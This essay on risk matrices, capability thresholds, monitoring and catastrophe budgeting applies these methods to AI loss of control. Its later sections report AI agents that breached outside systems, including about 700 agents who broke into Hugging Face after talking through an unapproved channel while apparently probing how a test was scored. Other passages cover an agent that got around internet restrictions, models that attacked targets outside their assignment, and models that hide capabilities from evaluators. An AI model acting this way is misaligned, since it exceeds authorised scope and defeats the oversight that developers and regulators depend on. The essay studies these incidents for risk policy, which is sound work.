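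Critics of matrices have a problem too, because a full quantitative analysis needs probabilities that nobody can estimate well for a loss of control. Cox's comparisons assume that somebody knows the true likelihood and loss, but a committee that knew them could calculate the expected loss without a matrix. Still, a committee doesn't need precise figures to avoid the mistake with Risk A and Risk B. It only needs to notice that one possible loss is 500 times as large as the other, which the usual five-point scale hides.

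### Repairing the matrix

Some of the faults are fairly easy to fix. On logarithmic scales such as the British ones, users should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The British likelihood bands rise by a factor of about 5 and the cost bands by a factor of 10, so one step in likelihood is worth about 0.7 of a step in cost. A suitable score is therefore

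0.7 × likelihood score + impact score.

This alone still leaves Risk A (5.7) below Risk B (6.8), because the impact scale stops at 5. The scale also needs a sixth band for losses of hundreds of billions of pounds and a seventh for trillions. Risk A then scores 7.7 and ranks above Risk B. The new bands would not correct the order if likelihood and impact were still multiplied, because Risk A would score 7 and Risk B 16.

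Mamuji and Etkin object to adding scores, as at least 18 American states did, because an event with no consequences could still score high for being frequent. In the Kansas formula, probability has a weight of 0.45 and magnitude 0.30. A trivial event in the highest of four probability bands therefore gets 2.1 from these two factors, while a disaster in the lowest probability band gets 1.65. The objection is right for scales that include zero or whose weights are unrelated to the width of their bands. It doesn't apply to a logarithmic scale, which has no zero and whose weights follow from the bands.

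The lowest likelihood band needs dividing as well. Otherwise a one in ten million chance of a £1 trillion loss would also score 7.7 and outrank Risk B, although its expected loss is only £100,000. An organisation that extended only the impact scale would go from neglecting unlikely catastrophes to overrating them.

According to Krisper, people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so adding a more extreme band can also make them more willing to use the previous last one. Logarithmic scales, however, make large differences look small. When Mamuji and Etkin redrew the 2015 British matrix on a linear scale, pandemics appeared far larger than every other risk.

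Another repair is to require officials to review every risk in the top impact band, whatever its likelihood score. The 2026 British grid shows only six risks in that band, so the extra work would be manageable. The rule protects against likelihood estimates that are far too low, and it would be especially useful where the knowledge behind an estimate is weak. It would stop working if departments learned to call everything catastrophic to get attention, because the top band would no longer help officials choose between risks.

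The most thorough fix is to replace the single point on the grid with a curve. Safety engineers draw F-N curves, which show how often accidents kill *N* or more people for each value of *N*, with both axes logarithmic. Financial analysts draw the same kind of curve for money and call it a loss exceedance curve. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a deviation or worse, a 2% chance of a bounded loss of control or worse, and a 0.05% chance of a strict loss of control. These fill three separate cells of a matrix but are three points on one curve. Splitting a scenario into smaller ones doesn't change the curve, because the analyst adds them all together before drawing it.

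A regulator can then draw a second line for the greatest risk it will tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should have a chance of no more than one in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in 100,000 a year. An event that would kill 1,000 people and has a 0.1% chance of happening over five years is about 20 times as likely as that limit allows, yet it would get the lowest likelihood score in the national register. The limit was meant for a single industrial site and can't simply be applied to a whole country or to AI, but the comparison shows that a risk in the lowest likelihood band can still be large.

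A committee can't determine from a curve or a repaired score how much worse one great disaster is than many small ones. Mamuji and Etkin describe a community that loses 1% of its wealth every year and another with a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The expected losses are equal, but the first community can probably go on indefinitely, while the second may never recover. A committee may therefore have a good reason to rank a rare disaster higher than its expected loss alone would place it, and it should write that reason down.

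### Capability thresholds

Many AI developers track what their models can do instead of rating how likely a catastrophe is. They set a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. The advantage is that researchers can at least partly test whether a model has a dangerous capability.

Tests don't always show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a developer may treat the threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards on that basis, without having established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Doubt about a danger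 leads to more protection under this approach, but may lead to a low likelihood score on a risk matrix.

This approach ignores how likely harm is if the model has the capability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could help someone make a weapon and, if it could, a 0.1% chance that someone would succeed in using it that way within five years. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.03%. If the second figure were 10%, the chance would be 3%, a hundred times higher. A developer that asked only whether it could rule out the capability would respond the same way in both cases.

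A minister also can't use capability thresholds to compare AI with floods, because rivers have no equivalent threshold. The method is least dependable for loss of control, because a model might hide a capability during testing, and developers might then be unable to rule it out however many tests they ran.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and for loss of control they mostly described research plans instead of safeguards.

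The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Staff at SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write it, and a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. The finding about tolerance is harder to dismiss, because a capability threshold depends on an unstated judgement about acceptable risk. When a company decides that helping a novice is dangerous but helping a trained biologist is not, it is guessing how many novices and how many trained biologists might cause a disaster.

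### Explicit limits on risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies state such judgements openly as risk thresholds, which specify how much an AI system may raise the probability of a given harm. They acknowledged that current risk estimates are too unreliable for companies to base each decision on them directly, so they recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds and relying mainly on the capability thresholds in daily decisions.

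For example, a company might accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes an attack killing more than 1,000 people. If its analysts think a certain capability would raise the chance to one in 1,000 without safeguards, the safeguards have to stop at least 90% of such attacks. Engineers can then test whether the safeguards work that well. Stelling and colleagues favour this reasoning because outsiders can check each step and see if the company later raises the limit.

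Bringing likelihood back also has a drawback, because the company's estimate may be wrong. In the example, if the true chance without safeguards is one in 100, stopping 90% of attacks leaves the risk at ten times the limit, even though the paperwork shows it as acceptable. A safety margin would help, as would publishing the range of estimates behind the figure. An explicit limit based on a bad estimate still seems better than a hidden one based on the same estimate, because a critic can find the mistake.

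Some developers rate likelihood and severity in a more traditional way. Nvidia's published framework, for instance, defines risk by its likelihood, its severity and how well people can control or detect it. This approach lets a company compare different kinds of risk using the same method as the rest of its business. But it also has the difficulties of a risk matrix, and another that Krisper finds in failure mode and effects analysis, a method from manufacturing. Engineers using that method multiply a severity score by other factors, including how easy the fault is to detect, so good detection can greatly reduce the total without making the hazard less severe. Detection might be little help with an AI system that could act faster than its operators.

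Koessler and Schuett mention another version of the matrix that combines consequences with vulnerability instead of likelihood. To rate its vulnerability, an AI company could ask how long its staff would need to shut a system down, and whether the shutdown would work if the system had copied itself elsewhere. Staff can rehearse a shutdown, but a rehearsal doesn't show how often they would need a real one.

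### The European tiers and the American framework

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks them to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers may also reflect the model's tendencies or risk estimates, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Companies therefore have to decide in advance what the next dangerous step would look like, which is harder to do honestly once a finished product is waiting for release.

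The code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and a risk matrix is one of the formats they may use. Using both tiers and estimates makes sense because the tiers can trigger safeguards even if the probability estimate is poor, while the estimate helps to show which tiers matter most. But each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could put similar models in different tiers. A regulator would have to compare the definitions before comparing the results.

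The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, stays closer to the traditional approach. It defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, tells organisations to set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources, and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST also provides for profiles adapted to sectors such as finance and health care. A hospital and a bank can use the framework with different scales, but nothing in it prevents either from multiplying scores and ranking Risk A last.

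NIST makes an exception where "catastrophic risks are present", and says an organisation should then safely stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage them. The framework gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for "catastrophic", and it is unclear how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as present. Few developers of advanced AI could continue if any chance above zero were enough. If the chance has to be substantial, somebody must estimate it first.

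## Why monitor a risk that is judged unlikely?

Some risks are too unlikely to justify an expensive defence and too harmful to ignore. An organisation can often watch such a risk for a small fraction of what the defence would cost, and buy the defence only if the danger seems to be growing. This is the main argument for monitoring. The argument fails when a disaster gives no warning, or when the warning comes too late to act on.

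### What a warning is worth

Suppose a government faces a 1% chance of losing £100 billion over five years, and could spend £2 billion now on a measure that would halve the loss. The measure would save £50 billion if the disaster happened, so at a 1% chance it would save £0.5 billion on average, a quarter of its cost. It would pay for itself only if the chance of disaster were above 4%, because 4% of £50 billion is £2 billion.

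The government could instead spend £10 million on a monitor. When the disaster is really coming, the monitor gives a warning 60% of the time. When it isn't, the monitor gives a false alarm 2% of the time. The chance of the disaster after an alarm is then

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 23%.

If 10,000 governments were in this position, 100 would be heading for the disaster, and 60 of those would get a warning. Of the other 9,900, 198 would get a false warning, so 60 of the 258 warnings would be correct.

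At 23%, the measure saves about £11.6 billion on average and costs £2 billion, a gain of £9.6 billion. The chance of an alarm is about 2.6%, so being able to act on one is worth about £250 million, or 25 times the price of the monitor. The government gains on average from monitoring even though more than three in four alarms are false.

The monitor is valuable only because an alarm raises the probability of disaster above 4%, the level at which the government would act. If the monitor gave false alarms 15% of the time, an alarm would raise the probability to only 3.9%. The government would still do nothing, so the monitor would be worthless. It would also be worthless if the false alarm rate stayed at 2% but the initial probability were 0.1%, since an alarm would raise that to only 2.9%. An organisation therefore needs a rough idea of the probability before it pays for a monitor.

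Monitoring can also be pointless when a risk is very large. If the possible loss were £1 trillion, the measure would be worth buying at once, and it would still be worth buying, though only just, even if the monitor raised no alarm, so a government should act without waiting for one.

### When a warning comes too late

In the £100 billion example, if half of the true warnings came too late for the measure to help, the monitor would be worth about £100 million. If every warning came so late that the measure could cut the loss by only a tenth, the monitor would be worth about £8 million, which is less than it costs. The monitor would be worth nothing if it gave no warning or left no time to act on one.

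AI loss of control could be such a case. An AI system might gain a dangerous ability suddenly between tests, or behave well only during them. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* notes that AI models can behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. The systems most capable of a strict loss of control are probably also the best at avoiding detection. A monitor that caught only 10% of true cases would again be worth about £8 million.

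This argument is weaker for lesser degrees of loss of control. A bounded loss of control would probably follow smaller failures that somebody could notice. Some responses are also fast. A developer can withdraw an agent's permissions or stop a training run within hours. Passing a law may take years, but governments can make late warnings more useful by preparing slow measures in advance, for example by drafting emergency powers.

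NASA has a category called "watch" for risks that don't yet justify mitigation. Managers track indicators of these risks and decide in advance what would make them act. Without that decision, watching a risk would differ little from accepting it.

### Asteroids

Astronomers have agreed in advance what to do if they find an asteroid that might hit Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, warns governments. SMPAG, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, brings together the space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect the asteroid. The two groups use these thresholds:

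| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | above 1% | over 10 metres | no limit stated |
| Start planning on the ground | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |

Mission planning starts at a lower probability than ground planning, presumably because a spacecraft takes years to design, build and fly.

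The thresholds were applied in 2025 to an asteroid called 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile had found it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reports that the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance rose as astronomers took more measurements. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which informed the United Nations that the chance had reached 1.3%. 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for such a notice, and the UN passed the warning to all its member states, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*.

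The mission planners met two days later. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, so it may not have exceeded their 50-metre threshold. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records that they concluded it was too early to take immediate action. SMPAG later said it was too early to recommend specific missions, and planned to reconsider when the asteroid faded from view in the spring, or earlier if the threat grew. The warning network decided at its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* to send another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10% and an all-clear if it fell below 1%.

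The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Five days later it was down to 0.004%, or one in 26,000, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out an impact (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*).

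When an asteroid is going to miss narrowly, we should expect the estimated chance of a hit to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better measurements might halve the length of the line, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2%. The chance keeps rising as the line shrinks, until the line no longer includes the Earth and the chance drops to almost nothing. So neither the rise nor the fall was a sign that the astronomers had made a mistake.

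The first response to the alarm cost little money. Governments received a notice, and at least 63 telescopes and other facilities supplied more than 500 observations, but nobody built a spacecraft or evacuated a city. Even at the peak, a warning of this kind should come to nothing 97% of the time, so a system that set off expensive measures at 1% would soon lose public support. Written procedures also helped. Borzych describes staff following them while wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a new American administration brought in officials who didn't know the rules.

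This monitoring costs far more than £10 million. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, puts the 2025 budget for finding and tracking these objects at $41 million. NASA is also building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find objects that are hard to see from the ground. Funding constraints delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in 2026, most of it for the telescope. The total would fall to around $80 million a year after the launch. Congress gave the telescope itself $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

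The survey is also unfinished, and a monitoring programme that finds no threat is reassuring only about what it has checked. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by April 2025 NASA had found about 45%. In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed closer than the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that an impact would have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

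### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers can study the smaller failures that might have led to a meltdown. In 1978 a committee reviewing the 1975 Reactor Safety Study recommended analysing these precursors. The American nuclear regulator set up a programme to do so in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts take a fault that happened and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the other failures needed for an accident would have followed. If equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the outage raised the chance of reactor core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. If the result is at least one in a thousand, the event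 is a "significant" precursor, and the regulator reports it to Congress.

For example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply in July 2024. It shut down automatically and its emergency diesel generators started. Analysts put the chance that such an event would damage the core at four in a million, so it counted as a precursor but was far from a significant one.

Analysts can then combine the near misses into an estimate of how often accidents happen. In simplified form,

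accident frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + …) / reactor-years,

where each *p* is the chance that one precursor would have led to core damage, and a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident, and have 50 precursors at one in 10,000 and two at one in 100. The chances add up to 0.025 over 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident in 40,000 reactor-years. The absence of accidents alone would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the rate was below about one in 330.

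In the first analysis, which covered 1969 to 1979, reviewers went through about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000, about 14 times lower. Precursors had become less serious, though no rarer, partly because plants had added safety features after Three Mile Island. Both analyses used the same criteria for choosing events, so comparing them is fairly safe. Sattison warns against reading longer trends into the programme's reports, because the criteria and models later changed so often.

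American plants must report these faults by law, and the regulator keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice a missing report. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". If plants could choose what to report, a fall in reported precursors might only mean that managers had become more secretive. Any AI equivalent of the programme would also need mandatory reporting and a way to notice missing reports.

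Counting near misses is a poor substitute for judging how serious each one was. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 near misses, which it calls precursors, over ten years, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74.

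### Warning signs for AI

In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from the most advanced systems was "still nascent". Governments and developers now have more to measure, but they have agreed on few triggers, which are preset thresholds that would lead to a stated response.

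The UK AI Security Institute, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, tests both what AI systems can do and what they tend to do. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This is close to what the committee wanted, because it measures a tendency that could contribute to a loss of control and can show whether that tendency is growing. The measure would become a trigger if the government said beforehand what it would do when the rate reached 10% or 30%.

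The government would also need to say what it is watching for. In February 2026 the science department was asked, in a parliamentary question, how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, answered in March without giving a definition. He described the institute's research on AI systems' ability to evade human control, and a fund of up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems to their intended goals. That research may produce better indicators, but officials need an agreed definition of loss of control to tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

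Developers' capability thresholds come closer to real triggers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, and OpenAI responded by limiting the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic publishes an indicator that has no such response attached. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A fast rise matters because AI systems that improve AI could shorten the warning time for all other risks. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, so an outsider should check them.

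A company can also change the threshold at which it has committed to act. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company may have had good reasons, but a threshold is less useful if the people it constrains can change it as they approach it.

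The European Union has a regulator that can impose large fines, and its code of practice already asks companies to define risk tiers. The European Commission has hired outside specialists to help its staff recognise signs that an AI model is evading human oversight. According to The Irish Times, it awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR; EquiStamp, which tests AI systems for weaknesses; and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field. METR has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such overlap is hard to avoid when so few people have the necessary skills, but it is a reason for the Commission to use more than one group.

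### The agent incidents of 2026

Several AI systems broke into or probed outside computers without permission in 2026. These incidents were real, not simulated, and they are the closest equivalent yet, for AI loss of control, to the precursors of a nuclear accident.

The largest was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out between 11 and 13 July during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

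Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A warning a week after an attack may be soon enough when agents are trying to understand a test, but it would be far too late if they were doing serious damage.

Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, in incidents dating back to April. Software from one model ran on 15 outside systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot,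 according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

The companies tightened their controls and paused some training and testing, and OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. The responses were fairly quick, but most were worked out after the event, whereas asteroid watchers had settled theirs years before 2024 YR4 appeared.

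All these incidents look like deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control, because people stopped the agents and the known damage was limited. As with a reactor fault, the useful question is how many of the steps towards a disaster actually happened:

| Step towards a strict loss of control | Seen in the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts outside its authorised scope | yes |
| It gets past the barriers meant to contain it | yes |
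| Many agents cooperate through an unapproved channel | yes, in July |
| The developer is slow to notice | yes, in July |
| The system keeps running despite a determined shutdown | not reported |
| It does damage that people cannot contain | no |

The incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail at leading companies. They are also strong evidence that many agents can fail together, which an analyst might have missed before July by treating 1,200 isolated agents as 1,200 separate small risks. The incidents give much less information about the last two rows, which distinguish a strict loss of control from a security incident. They don't show that the agents had a goal of escaping human control or could have survived a serious attempt to shut them down.

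The incidents also don't give a reliable yearly rate for ordinary AI systems. Several happened during hacking tests, where the agents' task was to attack something and a poorly defined test boundary could lead them to the wrong target. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ended without trouble. Part of the apparent rise may come from companies looking harder for incidents after July and publishing what they found.

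Nobody has a model of AI accidents good enough to calculate how close the July incident came to something worse. Suppose two barriers remained: the developer's ability to shut the agents down and society's ability to contain the damage. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of disaster was 1%, ten times the level at which the nuclear regulator reports a precursor to Congress. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of disaster was one in 10,000, a tenth of that level. Tests of how reliably companies can shut down their own agents would narrow this range more than another count of incidents would.

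### Changing the register entry

An official who keeps a register of AI risks should consider separately what the incidents show about each degree of loss of control. A deviation has now happened several times in one year, so it belongs in the top British likelihood band, for risks with a more than 25% chance of occurring over five years. Its impact score should stay low unless the damage grows.

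A bounded loss of control needs a calculation. Suppose the official had thought there was an 80% chance that developers' containment was sound and a 20% chance that it was weak. Suppose also that a break-in like the one in July had a 5% chance of happening in a given year if containment was sound, and a 60% chance if it was weak. After the break-in, the chance that containment is weak rises from 20% to

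(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

If the five-year chance of a bounded loss of control is 1% with sound containment and 4% with weak containment, the official's estimate doubles, from 1.6% to about 3.3%. Both figures fall in the 1–5% band, so the likelihood score stays at 3. A minister who looked only at the matrix would see no change after the most informative year of evidence so far. The entry should therefore include the estimate and its date next to the score.

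The evidence about a strict loss of control is too indirect to justify changing its likelihood rating much. But if the entry assumed that developers can keep agents inside their test environments, the official should delete that assumption and recheck whatever depended on it. The assumption that AI systems can't resist a determined shutdown still stands, and the rating now depends more heavily on it.

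The entry also needs triggers, each with a named person responsible for the response. If an agent kept running after its developer had tried to stop it, officials might require the developer to suspend similar systems within a day and tell other companies what to look for. If testers found that a model had hidden an ability from them, the developer might have to apply the next tier's safeguards until it could show they were unnecessary. These first responses should be limited enough that a false alarm does little harm, as with the asteroid notices. Companies should also have to report incidents on the same terms, so that a drop in reports reflects a drop in incidents.

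A yearly review would probably be too slow. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold between annual reviews.

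## How much is it worth spending on a small chance of catastrophe?

A government should keep spending on a risk until the last pound reduces expected loss by only a pound. Economists call this a marginal rule because it applies to each additional pound rather than to total spending. A modest monitoring programme can often pass this test, but a sea wall, a vaccine factory or a large research programme costs far more, and someone has to decide how big to make it.

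Suppose a disaster would cost £100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is £1 billion. The government can buy safety measures in blocks of £100 million, and it buys the best ones first:

| Block | Chance of disaster afterwards | Expected loss avoided by this block |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% | £400 million |
| Second | 0.4% | £200 million |
| Third | 0.3% | £100 million |
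| Fourth | 0.25% | £50 million |

The government should stop after the third block, which just breaks even, although a 0.3% chance of disaster remains. The fourth block costs twice what it saves. All four together cost £400 million and avoid £750 million of expected losses, but most of that gain comes from the first two.

The size of a risk therefore doesn't determine how much to spend on it. If nothing could change the 1% chance, the government should spend nothing on prevention, even with an expected loss of £1 billion. But spending £5 million would be worthwhile if it halved an expected loss of only £20 million. A committee that divides its money according to the colours on a risk matrix will tend to spend it on the largest risks, which may not be where it does the most good.

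### How high to build a dike

The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch government set up a body called the Delta Committee to prevent another such disaster, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked on the question of how high the dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he looked for the height that minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of all future floods. In simplified form, this total is

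kh + p₀e^(−αh)V/δ.

Here *h* is the height added to the dike in metres, and *k* is the cost per metre. *p₀* is the yearly chance of a flood at the present height, and α measures how quickly that chance falls as the dike rises. *V* is the damage from one flood. The discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which later losses count for less. Dividing a yearly expected loss by δ gives the present value of that loss over all future years.

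Raising the dike is worthwhile as long as the next centimetre saves more in expected flood damage than it costs. The two are equal at

h* = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(δk)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, suppose a dike now has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a flood would cost £10 billion, each extra metre costs £200 million and the discount rate is 4%. Suppose also that each metre makes floods ten times rarer, so α is about 2.3. The best height to add is then about 1.46 metres, which costs £292 million. The chance of a flood falls to about one in 2,900 a year, and the expected cost of all future floods falls from £2.5 billion to £87 million.

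If a flood would do ten times as much damage, the formula adds exactly one metre to the dike, which costs another £200 million and raises the budget by only about 70%. Similarly, an engineer who underestimates the present chance of a flood by a factor of ten will build the dike one metre too low, so rough estimates are fairly tolerable as long as α is known.

As protection becomes less effective (a lower α), the best budget first rises and then falls to zero. If each metre reduced the chance of a flood by about 70% instead of 90%, the best height to add would rise to 2.3 metres, and the budget to £463 million. But if each metre reduced it by only 2%, the first metre would save about £50 million and cost £200 million, so the government should build nothing.

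The Delta Committee used this economic analysis along with its own judgement. It recommended that dikes along the most populous part of the coast withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. It set lower standards for less valuable areas, which follows the logic of the formula, since the best remaining chance of a flood, δk/(αV), falls as the value the dike protects rises.

Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. Officials based these limits partly on a later version of the same cost-benefit analysis. They also wanted no one living behind a dike to have more than a one in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. This helps people in thinly populated areas, where an economic calculation alone might justify very little protection.

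### When a company has to pay more than the benefit

British safety law requires more of companies than the marginal rule does. A company must take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces this test to the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The government in the first example stopped after three blocks of spending, but a company facing the same choices might have to buy the fourth, because it costs only twice what it saves.

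HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, which include £1,336,800 for each death, the casualties would amount to about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion during the plant's life is about one in 4,000, so removing the risk is worth

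£37.1 million × 25/100,000 ≈ £9,300.

HSE considers a disproportion factor of more than 10 unlikely in this case. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor. This is still a small sum for an accident that could kill 20 people, because the accident is so improbable and the example counts only casualties.

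No fixed formula sets the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on choosing it. Nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The inspectors then judge each case separately.

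HSE also expects companies to allow for errors in their estimates, some of which could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose the chemical company rejects a £200,000 measure because it exceeds the £93,000 limit. The measure costs only about twice the limit, so if the company's estimates could be out by a factor of three, it hasn't made a convincing case for refusing. A company also can't use such a calculation to avoid following established good practice. AI developers have much less established practice to follow than chemical engineers, so a similar test for AI would depend more on uncertain calculations.

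Gross disproportion makes most sense for whoever creates a danger, since the people at risk usually haven't agreed to it and don't share the profits. If an AI developer's model had a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing £10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be £1 million a year. If the test applied with a factor of 10, the developer could have to spend up to £10 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk. A finance ministry has less reason to use such a factor, because if it pays £10 million for £1 million of safety, it may have to give up a hospital programme that would have saved more lives.

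### Why catastrophes can't have separate budgets

The marginal rule works for one project at a time only if the project is too small to make the whole country noticeably richer or poorer, and preventing a great catastrophe may be too large for that. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates this with an example of two future disasters that are certain to happen unless prevented. Each would halve consumption (everything people have to live on), and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future.

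They measure welfare in each period as −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so losing a given amount hurts more when people are poorer. Consumption starts at 1, and a total closer to zero is better:

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one of the two identical disasters and accept the other. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either disaster while the other still threatened them, so preventing each one looks worth its 35% cost. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Once they have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, slightly less than the 35% it costs.

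If people had faced only one disaster, they would have given up no more than 33% to prevent it, so the price of 35% would have been too high. The threat of a second disaster makes preventing the first more valuable, because people who may become poorer have more reason to protect what remains. An economist who studies a single catastrophe can therefore set its budget too low by ignoring the other dangers, or too high by ignoring what the country will spend on them.

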